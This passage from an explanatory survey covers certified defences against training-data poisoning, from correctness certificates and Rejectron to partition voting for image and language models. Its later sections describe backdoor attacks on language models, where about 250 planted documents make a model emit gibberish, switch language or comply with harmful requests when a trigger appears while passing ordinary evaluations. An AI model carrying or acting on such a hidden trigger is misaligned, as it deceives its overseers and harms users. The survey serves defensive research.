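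If the seller can also change each review's score by up to 0.01, and the filter runs on the text as it stands, guaranteed coverage falls another 10 percentage points to 69%.

A marketplace that doesn't know Θ can still get a lower estimate of its coverage by running the earlier 3η test on unlabelled reviews from Q.

### Rejecting suspicious groups of inputs

Certificates require every certified label to be correct. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a few mistakes, which makes it possible to bound the rejection rate for every class with finite VC dimension. In its model, PQ learning, the learner gets labelled examples from P and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any distribution Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to use h. The learner must rarely accept and misclassify an input from Q, and must rarely reject an input from P.

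The learner can't guarantee that it will reject few inputs from Q, since Q may be unlike anything in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of training on lung scans from before 2019, which contain no cases of COVID-19.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Find a function h in H that fits the training data.
2. Look for another function in H that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs that the learner still accepts.
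3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two functions disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The true function fits the training data, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, step 2 could have picked the true function and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the algorithm runs for at most 1/ε rounds, with one call to an ERM oracle in each. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from P.

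With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For threshold rules and δ = 5%, a million examples of each kind give at most 2.2% errors and 1.1% rejections. With 10,000 of each, the limits are about 19% and 9%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an error of order √(v/n) is unavoidable for some classes, whereas an error of order v/n is achievable, up to logarithmic factors, when P = Q.

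Rejectron differs most clearly from certificates on intervals when the training data contains no fake reviews. A learner that must never be wrong then abstains on every new review, while Rejectron accepts most of them and labels them genuine. It rejects a range of scores only if many test reviews fall in it and no training reviews do. This stops an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it thousands of times, but it doesn't protect the kettle review, where the attacker needs only one mistake.

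The guarantee also holds for a test batch chosen by an attacker who knows h and the training data. It still holds if the attacker adds correctly labelled training examples, since these can't rule out the true function, but it doesn't cover false labels. If the best function in H can be wrong on up to 1% of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

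### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study learners that accept or reject the whole test distribution Q. With high probability, the learner must accept if Q equals the training distribution P, and if it accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε under Q. A learner could satisfy both conditions by rejecting every Q that differs from P, so these conditions reveal little about how much shift a learner will tolerate.

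The optimal certificates and Rejectron both call an ERM oracle, which can be infeasible even for linear rules. The method of Klivans and colleagues is faster because it avoids the oracle. It assumes that P has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian distribution, but allows Q to be anything.

| | Certificates | PQ learning | Accepting or rejecting a test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every certified label is correct | Few test inputs are both accepted and wrong | If the learner accepts, few test inputs are wrong |
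| Limit on rejection | Depends on Θ | Few inputs from P | The learner accepts if Q = P |
| Unlabelled test data | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Assumption about P | None for correctness | None | Usually a specific form, for speed |
| Falsified training data | Up to a fraction η | Not covered | Not covered |

One of their methods closely resembles counting certificates. The learner trains on data from P, then measures the share of test inputs that fall where the remaining candidate functions disagree, and accepts if that share is small. This is efficient for linear rules through the centre of a Gaussian distribution.

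A learner that must never be wrong can fail badly when the boundary is away from the centre. Suppose there are 100 coordinates and the true boundary is at distance 10 from the centre, in an unknown direction. Almost every input is on the near side, and two such rules that point in opposite directions disagree with probability at most 2e^(−50), so no realistic sample could tell them apart. Yet about half of all inputs have length 10 or more, and for each of these, some such rule puts it on the far side. The learner would therefore have to abstain on about half of all inputs, although giving them all the same label would almost never be wrong.

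Klivans and colleagues handle such cases by comparing moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. If the moments of the test inputs match those of a Gaussian up to degree about log(1/ε), the inputs can't be concentrated far out in any direction. The rare label then stays rare, so the learner can accept the inputs and predict the common label. The method takes time d^(O(log(1/ε))) and guarantees a low error rate, but it provides no evidence about any particular input.

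Noisy labels weaken the guarantee. Let λ be the lowest total of training and test error for any single function in H. The standard guarantee is a test error of at most λ plus the lowest possible training error, plus ε. If P = Q and the best function is wrong on 2% of inputs, λ is 4%, so the guarantee is three times the best possible error plus ε, or 6% + ε.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term. The learner looks for a classifier h such that, for each function f in H, the share of test inputs on which h and f disagree is at most f's training error plus ε. It can check this without test labels. For any f, the test error of h is at most f's test error plus that share. Applying this to the f that achieves λ shows that h has a test error of at most λ + ε, or 4% + ε in the example. If there is no shift, an existing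 reduction turns such learners into one that reaches 2% + ε.

Stavropoulos is also the first to characterize how much data this kind of learning requires, in terms of how well the functions in H can fit random labels. For linear rules on Gaussian training data, the paper proves that a broad family of algorithms needs d^(Ω(1/ε)) time under the new benchmark.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, connect whole-set rejection to PQ learning. If the learner must work for every P, an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other. The harder direction starts from a learner that can only reject whole test sets. When it rejects, it has told P and Q apart using m inputs, so it can also tell them apart from a single input with a small advantage, of order 1/m. The proof amplifies this advantage by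 splitting the input space into regions of three kinds:

- In some regions, the original learner accepts, and the new one uses its classifier.
- In others, nearly all inputs come from Q, and the new learner rejects them.
- In the rest, nearly all inputs come from P, so mistakes there hardly affect the test error.

Whole-set rejection is therefore hard for linear rules without an assumption about P, even if the data have a gap around the boundary. An efficient algorithm for it would also learn DNF formulas (lists of alternatives, each a combination of conditions), which was a long-standing open problem when the paper appeared in May 2026.

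The learner can avoid this difficulty if, before seeing the test data, it can request labels for inputs it chooses. Klivans, Patel and colleagues use such requests to estimate the weight vector w of a linear rule to within γ/3. Among inputs of length 1, the learner accepts those at least 2γ/3 from the estimated boundary. The error in the estimate is too small to change the sign for these inputs, so the learner labels them all correctly. If too few inputs are that far from the boundary, the learner first transforms the data to spread the inputs out, and repeats the process on those that remain.

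The result is an efficient PQ learner for linear rules that makes no assumption about P or Q. Unlike Rejectron, it gives the correct label to every input it accepts, with high probability. It can handle inputs on the two arcs where a linear learner had to abstain everywhere, because it can query points off the arcs. These guarantees require truthful answers to its queries, so an attacker who can falsify the answers could still cause a confident mistake.

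## Measured certificates and observed attacks

Correctness certificates have had little experimental testing so far. In the paper that introduced robustly-reliable learners, Balcan and colleagues list only theorems as results, and Blum and Saless illustrate their results with pseudocode and small worked examples. The closest thing to a measurement is Gupta and colleagues' lower bound for linear classifiers, which was often zero on census data.

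Experiments would be worth running because they could test the assumption that the true function is in H. If the optimal learner trained on clean data and certified even one wrong label, the assumption would be false. A run without errors would be weaker evidence, since the assumption might still fail on inputs outside the test set.

Researchers have done much more with stability certificates, which don't depend on H and so also work for neural networks.

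### From votes to a budget

The measurements below build on a voting method from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It also inspired the voting learner of Gao and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker can't move it by reordering the data or changing other examples. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
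2. The learner trains one model on each part. It sorts the examples first and fixes the random seed, so the same part always produces the same model.
3. For a new input, every model votes, and the learner outputs the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and its closest rival has n₂, the prediction survives at least

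⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

additions and removals, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the marketplace splits 10,000 reviews into 100 parts, and 68 models label the kettle review fake while 32 label it genuine. Ties go to "genuine" because it is label 0. The certificate is (68 − 32 − 1)/2, rounded down to 17. After 17 changed votes the count is 51 to 49, and one more produces a tie, which "genuine" wins. One replacement can affect two parts, so the certificate covers only eight replacements.

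The method assumes that a single corrupted example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. That is very pessimistic, since one planted review among 100 will often change nothing. But the assumption makes the certificate valid for any deterministic training procedure, without requiring anyone to understand how a neural network responds to its data.

### Certified accuracy on images

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the learner labels correctly with a stability budget of at least b. The attacker may use the whole budget separately for each image, so the figures cover instance-targeted attacks. The last column below gives the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

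| Data set | Training images | Parts k | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
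| GTSRB (German road signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

These were the first certificates against general poisoning of this kind, and they are now mainly of historical interest. They show the trade-off in choosing k, the number of parts. No certificate can exceed about k/2, so large budgets require many parts, which leaves less training data for each model. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model is trained on about 20 digits and classifies half of the test images correctly, which is enough for an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, models trained on 50 images each are right less than a quarter of the time, and the vote is wrong more than half the time.

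*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into N/n parts of n examples, training a model on each, and taking a vote comes within a constant factor of that number, provided the models are as data-efficient as possible. So if the conjecture is true, better ways of voting can improve certificates by at most a constant factor, and larger gains have to come from learners that need less data.

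If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be split into parts. Levine and Feizi first trained a shared network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features. On CIFAR-10, the median budget was then 392 label changes, compared with 9 additions or removals before, and accuracy was 89%. On MNIST, the median was 645. On the easier task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, 95.5% of predictions were correct, and all of these withstood changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels. The marketplace would still have to use the smaller budgets, because a seller who can post new reviews isn't limited to changing labels.

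Later methods divide the training data among the models differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, following a fixed pattern, to obtain stronger certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also lists bagging, which trains models on random subsets and gives probabilistic guarantees, and hash bagging, which aims to protect as many predictions as possible from a single poisoned data set.

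Researchers need the true labels of the test images to compute certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 learner with 50 parts is wrong on about 30% of images without any attack, and some of those wrong predictions may have large stability budgets. Researchers can leave these out of the count, but a user with a new image can't tell whether its prediction is one of them. If the image is a random draw from the same source, there is about a 50% chance that the predicted label is right and withstands nine changes. The benchmark figure is of little use for an image chosen by an attacker.

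### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to text generation. The models vote on a token, add the winner to the text, and vote on the next one. Since changing any token can change everything after it, the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

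A guarantee that no token will change is often stricter than a user needs. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of a command, with 9 votes for "transfer", 8 for "send", 2 for "delete" and 1 for something else. Changing one vote can replace "transfer" with "send", which may be harmless. To get "delete", an attacker has to change five votes, moving three from "transfer" and two from "send". Ghitu and Wicker call a guarantee against harmful changes like this one validity, and they give an algorithm that computes it by repeatedly taking votes from whichever options are ahead.

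Their largest experiment tested tool calls, in which a model writes an instruction for another program, such as a payment system. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and used each part to fine-tune (further train for this task) a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter language model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different valid tool call. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 parts.

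Without any attack, the vote chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the original model. Each response took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running enough processors in parallel could remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of the network made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

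All 500 models also start from the same original model, and the certificate covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples. If an attacker poisoned the original model's training data, every copy may inherit the same bad behaviour and vote for it unanimously. The shared starting point probably also explains much of the agreement among models fine-tuned on just 100 examples each.

Certificates were much smaller for longer text. Ghitu and Wicker split a data set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained a model on each part, repeating this for three kinds of model with one to four billion parameters. A certificate of stability against nine changes requires all 20 models to agree. Under simple voting, the first token of the answer was stable against one change for 86–95% of prompts, and against nine changes for 10–46%. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens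 raised the range for nine changes to 42–62%. On average, simple voting certified about the first six tokens against one change, but half a token or less against nine.

Validity certificates covered more tokens, 20–25 for one change and 8–9 for nine, against an attacker who wanted a particular harmful answer. Ghitu and Wicker also report that the share of prompts with a protected first token at nine changes rises from 26–55% to 93–99% when the attacker has to use the same poisoned data set for a batch of 100 prompts. This doesn't help against the kettle seller, who needs to succeed on only one prompt.

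Voting may do much better against real attacks than the certificates suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certified budget, to make models bring up a chosen company or topic. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model and in less than 6% against the vote. But this result covers one existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might design a better one.

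### Accurate models can be easier to attack

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* compares different kinds of model under attack, using the MNIST digits. It starts with a nearest-neighbour vote, in which the K closest training images determine the label, because the size of attack needed to change the label can be calculated exactly. If the correct label leads its closest rival by g votes, an attacker must replace g/2 training images, rounded up, to overturn it.

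Robustness to additions and replacements grew almost in proportion to K, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With large K, accuracy stayed at around 80% even when an attacker could choose a different set of 100 of the 60,000 training images to replace for each test image. Attackers who could only remove images had to remove many more, because removals helped them only when images with the wrong label entered the neighbourhood.

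For other models, no efficient attack is known to be the best possible, so Gao and colleagues used a simple one. They added copies of the test image to the training data, with the label that the model considered second most likely. They tried this on logistic regression, two small neural networks and a larger one called AlexNet. The neural networks were more accurate without an attack but typically less robust under it. A nearest-neighbour vote with large K did better under attack but was somewhat less accurate without one.

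Gao and colleagues' explanation is that accurate models also tend to fit their training data closely, including the planted examples. This agrees with the theory of correctness certificates. A threshold rule can fit planted copies of the kettle review labelled genuine only by getting 20 other reviews wrong, but a model flexible enough to make an exception for one input can fit them without getting any other review wrong.

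Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its data too closely, improved accuracy when there was no attack. Under attack, networks trained with these methods did worse than one trained without them.

The neural network results are only upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower accuracy further. They also come from small models and an easy data set, so they don't show that accuracy and robustness always conflict.

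Gao and colleagues also summarize such curves by the average number of corruptions needed to make a prediction wrong, which they prove equals the sum of the accuracies under attack at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on. If accuracy is 90% with no corruption, 50% with one corrupted example, 10% with two and zero after that, the average is 1.5. The same sum over certified accuracies gives a lower bound on that average.

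### A near-constant number of documents

Large language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need that many.

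They studied backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

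Souly and colleagues got similar results in two further experiments. In the first, they continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack needed somewhat more of them when they made up a large part of each training batch. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same pattern.

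The poisoned chat models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the backdoor.

The planted behaviours were simple, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the study didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. It also didn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

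Getting 250 documents into a web-scale data set does not seem hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining data set. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.27% of the training data is roughly 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

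### Counts and fractions

The table lists certified budgets alongside the sizes of successful attacks. The attack on instruction tuning, which Souly and colleagues cite from earlier work, made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

| | Training examples | Share of training data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median certificate, MNIST | 509 | 0.85% |
| Median certificate, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.018% |
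| Median certificate, road signs | 20 | 0.05% |
| Median certificate, tool calls | 249 | 0.5% |
| Attack on instruction tuning | 100 | not given |
| Attack on pretraining, 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% of tokens |
| Attack on pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so a certificate larger than an attack elsewhere in the table wouldn't necessarily have stopped it. But the table does show why a poisoning budget should be given as both a count and a percentage. Certifying 0.001% of the data would more than cover the 250 documents used to attack the largest pretrained model, but not the same 250 documents in the smallest.

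When the number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant, the attacker's share shrinks as the data grow, which helps certificates stated as fractions. For example, if a seller can corrupt 250 reviews, the optimal learner with threshold rules and evenly spread scores can certify about 90% of new reviews after training on 10,000, and 99.9% after training on a million.

The theory suggests a reason why more clean data did not protect the language models, though the experiments did not test it. The budget for a prediction depends on how many clean examples contradict the attacker's preferred answer. For the kettle review there were 20 such examples, and with ten times as much data there would be about 200. If a trigger phrase appears in no clean document, there are no such examples, however large the dataset. A model that misbehaves only after the trigger fits all the clean text perfectly,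 so a learner that certifies correctness for a class containing such models would have to abstain on every prompt with the trigger. This does not explain the figure of 250. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples before it learns the behaviour.

Voting could in principle certify a prediction against 250 planted documents, but at pretraining scale the voting models would have to be very small. The certificate would take about 501 models, all in agreement. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the tokens. Ten times as much text would allow models ten times as large with the same certificate, so this defence, unlike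 ordinary training, benefits from more data if the number of planted documents stays fixed.

The published certificates also come from ordinary prompts, not from prompts that contain a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* states that voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data, but Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. A certificate computed for a prompt containing the trigger is valid, but it may be far lower than the published figures. Suppose that 250 poisoned examples land in 250 of the 500 parts, one in each, and that each example plants a backdoor in the model trained on its part. The 500 models may still agree on every ordinary prompt, with certificates near the maximum, and then split evenly when the trigger appears. The certificate for that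 prompt would be close to zero, and the user would have to notice the low value before acting on the answer.
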